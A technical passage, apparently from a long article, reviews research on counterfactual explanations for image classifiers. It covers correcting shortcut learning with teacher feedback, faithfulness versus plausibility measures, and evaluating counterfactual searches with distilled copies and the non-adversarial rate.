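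This also explains how the method can work when the shortcut and the class match in every training image. The images don't show which feature is the right one, so that information comes from the teacher. Methods that give more weight to the rare exceptions can't help in this case, because there are no exceptions.

Delzer and Bender add only the false counterfactuals to the training data. True counterfactuals usually resemble images already common in that data, so adding them would increase the imbalance.

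### Accuracy before and after

In the 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues used photographs of faces, half of which showed blond people. As a shortcut, they introduced the opacity of a copyright tag, a shift in brightness or a shift in colour. On a test set without the shortcut correlation, the accuracy of the uncorrected networks fell as low as 50%, which is chance level. The oracle, trained on the full set of photographs, reached 91%. With 500 counterfactuals per round, the corrected networks approached the oracle's accuracy.

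*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* gives exact average group accuracies for a later version with a different counterfactual search. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut, and the average weights them equally. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, so it scores 50%.

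A rise of ten percentage points means more when few errors remain. In 2025, Bender and colleagues therefore defined the gain as the share of the remaining error that the correction removes:

$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{100\%-\text{accuracy before}}$$

An improvement from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%, while one from 50% to 60% is a gain of only 20%. The gain is negative if the correction makes the network worse. Applied to the five datasets, the formula gives these results:

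| Task | Shortcut | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 89% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 58% |
| Blond or not | Sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | 23% |
| Breast cancer metastases | Colour of the hospital's stain | 55.3% | 78.7% | 52% |
| Type of follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% | 53% |

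The gain depends on the accuracy before the correction. Delzer and Bender report the same final accuracy for the follicles but a starting accuracy of 72.5%, which lowers the gain from 53% to 41%. They also tested four datasets in which the shortcut was misleading for only one of the two classes. The gains were 73% for the squares, 67% for smiling and 46% for blond hair, but zero for the cancer images, where accuracy stayed at 75.4%. Retraining only the network's last layer on a small balanced set of images raised accuracy on the cancer images to 81.8%, but this requires knowing which training images contain the shortcut.

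Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average group accuracy of the five correction methods on six of the nine datasets. Delzer and Bender also worked on the earlier paper, and five of their nine final accuracies are the same as in the table above, so their study is not an independent replication.

The counterfactual search matters as much as the teacher. When three other searches based on diffusion models replaced the one in the table, accuracy on the cancer images was 48–55% after the correction, no better than before it. An oracle can only correct faults that the search finds. If the search produces an adversarial example, the oracle will usually, and correctly, assign it the original class, and the image will count as a false counterfactual. But the image is only a noisy picture of the same tissue, so retraining on it doesn't supply the missing combinations of stain and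 disease.

### Human teachers

Bender and colleagues treat the oracle mainly as a reproducible substitute for a human expert, since people who need to correct a biased network rarely have a clean dataset. In 2023 they compared teachers on the face images, using a brightness shortcut that always matched the class. One human teacher judged images one by one. Another used a map that placed similar changes close together and drew boxes around groups of invalid changes. Both led to results similar to the oracle's. The network's accuracy on biased validation data started higher than the oracle's accuracy on the clean test set, but fell as the network improved. Feedback accuracy rose along with clean test accuracy, so it was the better guide to when to stop.

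*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* repeats the comparison on the squares, with a weaker shortcut and two more teachers. One new teacher was a simple program that checked whether most of the change fell on the relevant part of the image, and the other accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random. The oracle improved the network the most, and the human and the program also helped. The random teacher reduced the network's accuracy to chance level, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgement and not just from more images.

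Delzer and Bender made four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, so a person judging them all would have had to make about 4,000 decisions. In 2026, Bender and colleagues reduced this to one decision per type of change. Their method uses a ready-made dictionary of 6,144 directions in the internal representation of a large image model. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable visual feature. The method changes images along one direction at a time and ranks the directions by how often the change flips the classifier's prediction. A person then looks at a few pairs of images for each of the top directions and decides whether the feature is relevant.

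For a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars, this revealed that a view straight down a receding track influenced the prediction. Correcting this raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a gain of 21.6%. This small rise is more typical of classifiers trained on natural photographs than the large rises on datasets with deliberately strengthened shortcuts.

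### When a failed transfer is the useful result

A "false" counterfactual is false only as an example of the target class. If fading a copyright tag makes a network predict "not blond", the counterfactual correctly shows that the network uses the tag, and the clean oracle's unchanged prediction shows that it should not. If every counterfactual flips the explained model's prediction, feedback accuracy is the original oracle score computed with a clean oracle, and a low value may reveal a fault in the model rather than in the explanation. A search that changed only hair colour would score higher but would not reveal that the network relies on the tag.

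A broader objection to using transfer as a mark of quality is that it can hide what is unusual about a particular network. Suppose one lender's network has accidentally learned to mark down applications submitted on a Sunday. A counterfactual that moves the application to Monday changes this network's decision but no other network's. Anyone who kept only the counterfactuals that work on several networks would discard it and perhaps recommend a higher income instead. That advice might well be correct for every lender, but it would conceal this lender's penalty for Sunday applications.

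### The case for faithfulness

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) raise a similar concern about generators in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The network classified all three results as a 7 with high confidence. One was almost identical to the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third looked much more like a real 7. The third came from REVISE, Joshi and colleagues' method, which searches through a generator. The image's realism may therefore reflect what the generator has learned about digits rather than what the classifier has learned.

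To separate the two, Altmeyer and colleagues compare a counterfactual $x'$ for the target class $y^+$ with two distributions:

$$\text{plausible: } x'\sim p(x\mid y^+),\qquad \text{faithful: } x'\sim p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$$

A plausible counterfactual resembles real members of the target class. A faithful one resembles what the network, with weights $\theta$, treats as typical of that class. An ordinary classifier doesn't generate examples, but one can obtain them by treating its output as an energy. The energy $E_\theta(x\mid y^+)$ is minus the network's raw output for the target class, so it is low where the network responds strongly. Starting from a random input, a sampler repeatedly moves towards lower energy and adds some noise $r_j$:

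$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\epsilon\, r_j$$

A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from the resulting samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the target class. Neither measure uses an oracle.

ECCCo searches for counterfactuals without a generator. It adds a penalty for high energy and a penalty for uncertainty to the usual terms for flipping the prediction and for distance from the original. The uncertainty penalty uses conformal prediction, which calibrates the network on held-out data and lists every reasonable label for an input. The penalty applies when the list contains more than one label.

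They compared the methods on a table of Californian housing data, using two kinds of network. The ordinary networks learned only to classify, while the joint energy models also learned to generate realistic examples. In both cases, several networks made predictions together. Lower values are better:

| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
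| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Joint energy | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Joint energy | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Joint energy | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE produced by far the most realistic counterfactuals, but they were hardly more faithful than those from the plain search. ECCCo's counterfactuals were more faithful but much less realistic. For the joint energy models, ECCCo and REVISE gave nearly the same results on both measures. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces realistic counterfactuals only when the network has learned what realistic data look like. It can therefore help people recognise networks that have not learned this.

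The evidence for ECCCo's faithfulness is weaker than its ranking suggests. ECCCo's search lowers the same energy that the sampler uses, which gives it an advantage on this measure. Even so, for the ordinary networks it was only 7% less unfaithful than REVISE, while its implausibility was more than three times as high. An ordinary classifier also may not represent what typical members of a class look like, since its training never required it to. Its response to extreme inputs may be a poor guide to how it classifies a real applicant.

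### The case for plausibility

A loan applicant has reason to want a plausible counterfactual. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues argue in *Counterfactual Training* (2026) that applicants who follow a counterfactual's advice should end up with finances like those of borrowers who have repaid their loans. A faithful counterfactual could instead show them how to exploit a weakness in the network, which would help neither them nor the lender if they then failed to repay. Realistic changes are also more likely to still work when the model changes, as Pawelczyk and colleagues found on credit data.

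Realistic counterfactuals can even help expose a fault. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model that keeps their counterfactuals realistic, the gain on the squares fell from 93.4% to 32.8%. A teacher can recognise a changed background as irrelevant, and the network can learn from the corrected example, but unstructured noise is much less informative.

This is a weaker kind of realism than plausibility as Altmeyer and colleagues define it. A photograph of a blond woman without a copyright tag is realistic, but it isn't typical of the class "not blond". Counterfactual knowledge distillation depends on images like this, which look real but don't belong to the target class. If the search required plausible members of the target class, it would have to change her hair as well, and the teacher would have no reason to reject the result.

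### Training networks so that the two coincide

The housing results depended more on the network than on the search. Even the plain search was less unfaithful on the joint energy models than any method was on the ordinary networks. Counterfactual training, the 2026 proposal, therefore changes the network and not the explanation method. During training, it repeatedly makes counterfactuals for the current network and compares them with real examples $x^+$ of the target class. It adds this term to the usual classification loss:

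$$E_\theta(x^+\mid y^+)-E_\theta(x'\mid y^+)$$

Minimising the term lowers the energy of real examples and raises that of the counterfactuals, so the network learns to respond less strongly to unrealistic changes. As the counterfactuals become more like real examples, the two effects increasingly cancel out. The method also saves from each search intermediate steps in which no feature has changed by more than a small amount, and trains the network to give them their original label, as in adversarial training. A further penalty keeps the energies from growing too large.

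Altmeyer and colleagues compared networks trained in this way with conventionally trained ones on nine datasets, using ECCCo to make the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals' average distance from real examples fell by 16%. The largest reduction was 59%, on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. On three of the four real tabular datasets the distance fell by 10–11%, and on the fourth, a census dataset, it hardly changed. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, improved by 25% on average. That average includes handwritten digits, where the measure worsened by 70% with a standard error of 218 percentage points. Without the digits, the average improvement would be 37%.

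These figures cover only searches that reached the target class. On the census data, the success rate fell from 99% to 68%, and on a table of credit card customers it fell from 100% to 72%. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this drop to removing easy but meaningless solutions, and expect longer searches to succeed more often. Accuracy on ordinary test data was mostly unchanged, and the networks became much harder to fool with adversarial examples.

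Comparing the methods used to generate counterfactuals for training gives some further support for faithfulness. ECCCo generally led to the largest improvements, while REVISE, which relies on a separate generator, regularly led to smaller ones and sometimes made the results less plausible. If the generator is responsible for the realism, the counterfactuals may not show the network's own faults, and training then has less to correct.

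Counterfactual training, however, has no teacher and uses the training data as its standard of realism. If all the circles in that data are large and all the squares are small, a large square is unlike the real examples of either class. Comparison with those examples encourages the network to use both shape and size, but doesn't encourage it to favor shape when the two conflict.

A person can tell the method to protect a feature. The comparison then ignores differences in that feature, and the network has to separate the classes by other means. Altmeyer and colleagues designed this for features that applicants can't change, such as age, but it could also discourage the network from using a known shortcut. The person would have to know the shortcut in advance, unlike a teacher who only judges whether the class has changed. The protection is also unreliable. On a standardised measure, the network's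 sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero for the credit card customers, but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on Give Me Some Credit.

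## Distilled copies as oracles and the non-adversarial rate

People who have a biased network usually have only biased data, so they can rarely train an oracle on cleaner data. A distilled copy is much easier to get because it requires only the explained model and ordinary, unlabeled inputs to run it on. In 2025, Bender and colleagues used such copies to calculate the non-adversarial rate, the share of the explained model's flips that the copy reproduces.

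### What the copy learns

In the earlier two-feature example, the explained model was $f=x_1+3x_2$, and $x_2$ was always zero in real data. The model's outputs on those data don't depend on the weight on $x_2$, so a distilled copy can't learn that weight and is no more likely to share it than any other independently trained network.

A shortcut, by contrast, affects the outputs on real data. Suppose $f$ distinguishes circles from squares by size and gives very large circles a higher output than moderately large ones. The copy has to use size to match these outputs, whereas a network trained only on the labels could have learned shape. The training data may also include a few small circles, which $f$ misclassifies as squares. Training on their correct labels would discourage the shortcut, but the copy is trained on the outputs of $f$ and so learns the same mistake. A distilled copy is therefore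 more likely to share a shortcut than a network retrained on the original labels.

The copy also learns any oddity that affects real inputs. The lender's network marks down real applications filed on Sundays, so a distilled copy would probably learn the penalty and confirm the counterfactual that moves an application to Monday. Independently trained networks would reject that counterfactual. The copy is therefore a good oracle for auditing that lender but a poor one for studying the data.

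Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, train the copy from scratch so that an attack on the original's weights won't also work on the copy. This isn't always possible, because many classifiers are now a single linear layer on top of a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. Retraining only that layer gives nearly the same classifier, so its agreement with the original would mean little.

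### Four searches on faces, squares and tissue

In 2025, Bender and colleagues compared four search methods, all of which use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic. DiME adds noise to the photograph once and uses the classifier's gradient to guide the removal of the noise. FastDiME does the same with an approximation of the gradient that takes less compute, and confines the changes to part of the image. ACE filters the gradient by passing it through the diffusion model, penalises differences from the original, and then resets parts of the image to the original pixels.

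The fourth method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), is their own:

1. Distil the explained model $f$ into a smoothed copy $\hat f$. The training includes blended images, adversarially perturbed images and softened labels, so that the copy's output changes more gradually than that of $f$.
2. Add noise to the current image, remove it with the diffusion model, and follow the gradient of $\hat f$ back through this process.
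3. Reset parts of the image to the original pixels, including any region that an earlier counterfactual for the same image has already changed. This forces each new counterfactual to find a different change.
4. Stop when the original model $f$ gives the target class.

Three of the tests used ResNet-18 classifiers with shortcuts described earlier: a copyright tag for smiling faces, background brightness for the small squares in the Square data, and the hospital for cancer in tissue images. In the table, "confirmed" is the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate, and the gain is the share of the classifier's errors that retraining on the counterfactuals removes.

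| Data | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Confirmed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 37.8% |
| | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| Square | ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4% | 0% |
| | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 8.8% | −3.3% |
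| | SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 16.5% | 7.0% |
| | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 46.5% | 16.3% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 53.0% | 22.0% |

On the tagged faces, DiME flipped the explained model in 88.5% of attempts, but the copy reproduced only about one in eight of those flips. On faces without the tag, the copy had reproduced 91.0% of DiME's flips of a smile classifier, so the rate depends heavily on the model being explained. A classifier that relies on a small tag responds less to changes in the mouth, so DiME may flip it with noise that affects only that classifier. SCE's rate on the tagged faces also depended on the explained model. It fell from 100% to 63.9%, only nine points above ACE's, when a vision transformer replaced the ResNet-18.

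A copy that has learned to rely on the tag will flip when the tag fades, so SCE's 100% on the tagged faces doesn't mean that it changed people's smiles. The gain of 69.6% suggests that many of the counterfactuals changed the tag, since a classifier learns to ignore the tag by training on images in which the tag has changed and the smile has not.

ACE's non-adversarial rate of 100% on the Square data is based on too few flips to be informative, and retraining on its counterfactuals did not improve the classifier. Bender and colleagues rank SCE first on the non-adversarial rate in five of their six settings, which is true only if this ACE result is excluded. On the tissue images, more of DiME's flips than of ACE's carried over to the distilled copy, but retraining on DiME's counterfactuals made the classifier worse, while retraining on ACE's improved it.

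Bender and colleagues also removed parts of SCE one at a time on the Square data. Without the diffusion model, the flip rate fell from 100% to 48.5% and the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%, so keeping the search near the data manifold accounts for much of the transfer. Without the steps that limit how much of the image changes, the non-adversarial rate fell only to 93.6%, but the gain fell from 93.4% to 68.7%. The classifier relied mainly on the background, and these counterfactuals changed the background only about a quarter as often as they should have. Nearly all of them transferred to the copy, even though together they gave a misleading picture of what the classifier uses.

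### Searching on one copy and scoring with another

SCE's search follows the gradient of one distilled copy, and the test uses another. SCE counterfactuals must also flip the original model's prediction, so they are fitted to two networks before the test, while the other three methods fit their counterfactuals to one. This could give SCE an advantage. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial images made to fool four networks at once were much more likely to produce the target class on a fifth.

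The version of SCE without the diffusion model still searched on a distilled copy, but its non-adversarial rate was only 41.4%, so searching on a copy does not guarantee a high rate. The version without the smoothed copy would be a more direct test, but it flipped only 2% of images, too few for its 50% rate to be informative.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) provides better evidence, because it varied only the source of the gradient in a search, using a classifier of blond hair. With the original classifier's gradient, the non-adversarial rate was 44.4%. SmoothGrad, which averages that gradient over several noisy versions of the input, raised the rate to 80.0% without using a copy. A smoothed distilled copy raised it to 86.7%. The published percentages fit a test on 100 images, with 28 of 63 flips confirmed for the plain gradient, 56 of 70 for SmoothGrad and 72 of 83 for the copy. At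 these sample sizes, the difference between SmoothGrad and the copy could easily be chance.

Most of the improvement is therefore possible without a distilled copy, although two other alternatives to the plain gradient helped less, reaching only 52.2% and 55.4%. The network that Zeid and Bender used for scoring was trained much like the one used for searching, including on adversarial examples. Adversarially trained networks tend to share weaknesses, so some of the agreement may come from this shared training. Scoring the same images with a copy trained without adversarial examples would help show how much.

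A search on a copy can still produce a good explanation. If the copy has learned the main behaviour of $f$ and few of its quirks, its gradient may lead to more informative changes than the gradient of $f$. This possible advantage matters when the non-adversarial rate is used to rank SCE against methods that search on $f$ directly.

### Molecules that fail a chemistry check

Two networks can also agree about an input that could not exist. Bechtoldt and Bender applied the non-adversarial rate to molecules, for which software can check whether each atom has a permitted number of bonds. In one task, detecting benzene rings, CF², a method that can only delete bonds, flipped the explained network's prediction on 56.6% of molecules, and the copy reproduced 97.2% of those flips. None of CF²'s counterfactuals passed the software's validity check.

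Some of these failures may be due to notation, because a benzene ring with one bond deleted still has its other bonds marked as aromatic, a type that makes sense only in a complete ring. But the problem also occurred beyond CF² and benzene. When the task was to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, the copy reproduced 81.1% of the flips from C2Explainer, a method that can also add bonds, although only 0.2% of C2Explainer's counterfactuals were valid. The explained network received no information about bond types, so training a copy on its answers doesn't teach the copy to reject impossible molecules.

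The results also depended on which network was being explained. On the mutation task, C2Explainer's flip rate fell from 98.4% to 68.8% when Bechtoldt and Bender replaced the network from C2Explainer's original paper with their own.

### High transfer and little gain

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues compared SCE with their disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) and reported the gain next to the non-adversarial rate. DiDAE changes images along one direction at a time in a large pretrained network's internal representation. To find which way to move along each direction, it fits a linear approximation of the explained classifier to the representation rather than following a gradient. It then moves the image to the lowest or highest value that the feature takes in a set of real images. A diffusion model turns the result back into a picture, reusing noise recorded from the original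 to keep the rest of the photograph similar. On faces, DiDAE makes about 14 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

The comparison also included DAE, an older diffusion autoencoder that moves every image along a single direction, straight across the classifier's boundary. The CelebA-Blond task was to recognise blond hair, and sex was a shortcut that matched hair colour in 98% of the training images. The ± values are standard deviations across runs.

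| Method | Runs | Confirmed flips, all images | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 4 | 53.6% | 95.4 ± 2.9% | 5.0 ± 13.8% |
| DiME | 1 | 19.5% | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| ACE | 1 | 25.0% | 32.7% | 7.1% |
| FastDiME | 4 | 8.4% | 28.5 ± 9.3% | 13.1 ± 3.2% |
| SCE | 1 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 4 | 58.9% | 82.7 ± 2.6% | 35.5 ± 2.3% |

The copy confirmed nearly all of DAE's flips and only a fifth of DiME's, but DiME's gain was three times as high as DAE's, which was the lowest of the six methods. The method with the higher non-adversarial rate also had the higher gain in just 7 of the 15 pairs of methods. This happened more often on the other datasets, in 12 pairs on Square and 10 on the tissue images.

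A simple calculation shows how a method can have high transfer and a low gain. Suppose the classifier adds up two cues, hair and sex, each worth −1 for a dark-haired man and +1 for a blond woman. Now take a copy that weights hair by 0.9 and sex by 1.1:

| Change to a dark-haired man | Explained model | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| Hair and sex | +2 | +2 |
| Hair only | 0 | −0.2 |
| Sex only | 0 | +0.2 |

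DAE tends to change both cues, which moves the image well past both boundaries, so the copy's prediction flips too. But the hair is now actually blond, so the teacher in counterfactual knowledge distillation accepts the counterfactual as true. This version of the procedure leaves true counterfactuals out of the training data, so the classifier learns nothing from them.

Changing only the person's sex puts the image on the decision boundary, where small differences between the two networks determine whether they agree. If the explained model's prediction flips, the teacher rejects the counterfactual because the hair hasn't changed. The image is then added to the training data with its original label, which trains the classifier to ignore sex. The copy can therefore be least reliable on some of the images that are most useful for retraining. Bender and colleagues describe the same effect on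 DiDAE's flips, where the result is close to chance when one cue changes and the other still supports the original class.

The calculation also shows that gain is a limited measure of quality. A counterfactual that changes only hair colour is a correct example of the target class but adds nothing to the gain. If the classifier had no shortcut, even a perfect method would have little to correct, so its gain would be small.

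### Masks and textures on faces

SCE's 96.5% on CelebA-Blond has a different weakness. Bender and colleagues warn that a pattern can change the prediction of every classifier trained on the same data without changing what the image shows. Such a pattern would pass the test with the distilled copy. If it also affected the oracle they use to measure which features changed, it would score well on their other measures of explanation quality too. They give SCE as an example because it often flips the classifier's prediction by painting masks and textures on faces, and the copy's prediction usually flips too.

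They therefore rank gain as the strongest evidence, because it is based on accuracy measured on real photographs that no method has altered. They argue that meaningless patterns can't raise gain, since retraining on them teaches the classifier nothing about hair. Unselected examples come second. They drew sixteen faces at random and published both attempts by every method, including failures. The non-adversarial rate and similar scores come last, as necessary but not sufficient conditions.

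The sixteen faces help to explain the scores. DiME and ACE flipped the classifier's answer for most of them with faint, low-contrast changes, which fits their low non-adversarial rates. FastDiME rarely flipped any. DiDAE's images usually showed a believable change of hair colour or sex, even when the classifier's answer stayed the same. However, the judgement that SCE's changes are meaningless comes from the people who developed DiDAE, although their lead author also developed SCE. They suggest a blinded study in which people would judge unselected images from every method.

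In 2025, Bender and colleagues had interpreted similar changes more favourably. SCE had made a classifier less likely to classify faces as smiling by adding heavy make-up or outlining the face in black, without changing the smile. Bender and colleagues presented these as two strategies the classifier used. Both interpretations may be right. If a black outline reliably changes the outputs of the classifier and its copy, it provides accurate information about the classifier that an auditor would want. But it is not evidence that outlines have anything to do with smiling, and a viewer may struggle to tell what the classifier is responding to.

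SCE also had the second-highest gain on CelebA-Blond, so at least some of its images must have been useful for retraining. A few useful images may be enough. On the Square data in the 2026 study, DiME produced confirmed flips for only 8.0% of images but still reached a gain of 69.1%.

### How stable the gain is

Gain depends on more than the counterfactuals' quality as explanations. In one run on CelebA-Blond, Bender and colleagues replaced DiDAE's image generator with another. The non-adversarial rate barely changed, from 84.6% to 84.8%, but the gain fell from 32.7% to 18.3%. With the original generator, collecting one teacher judgement per direction instead of one per image lowered the gain to 20.9%.

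Several of the comparisons also rest on a single run. Bender and colleagues ran DiME, ACE and SCE only once each on the face and tissue images, because each run takes days of computing time. Repeated runs can differ widely. DAE's gain averaged 5.0% across four runs with a standard deviation of 13.8 points, so at least one run must have made the classifier worse. DiDAE's lead over SCE on CelebA-Blond, 35.5% against 23.4%, is therefore less certain than DiDAE's own small standard deviation suggests.

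DiDAE had another advantage on that dataset, because Bender and colleagues found its two directions using labels for hair colour (the relevant feature) and sex (the shortcut). The SCE search doesn't need these labels. On the tissue images they found DiDAE's directions without labels, and its gain was 35.0 ± 10.0%, compared with 22.2% for the single SCE run. On Square, the only dataset where both methods had four runs, SCE had the larger gain, 90.6 ± 1.0% compared with 77.0 ± 2.2% for DiDAE.

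Earlier results on CelebA-Blond had also favoured SCE. In January 2026, Bender and Morik reported a gain of 23.4% for SCE and 20.4% for DiDAE. By October, DiDAE reconstructed the original image more exactly and used a different rule for how far to move it, and its gain had risen to 35.5%. In a March test with the same shortcut, Zeid and Bender found a gain of only 15.0% for SCE, with a non-adversarial rate of 98.9%. DiME had a higher gain of 21.7% but a non-adversarial rate of 19.5%.

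The 2025 and October 2026 results are not directly comparable either. The 2025 study explained classifiers that started from pretrained weights, while the later study trained its ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch. The blond-hair data in the 2025 study also had no deliberately strengthened shortcut. On Square, DiME's non-adversarial rate was similar in both studies, at 28.4% and 32.7%, but its gain rose from 9.3% to 69.1%. ACE's gain rose from zero to 38.8%, with a standard deviation of 38.8 points across four runs. Two runs near zero and two near 78% would produce this mean and standard deviation.
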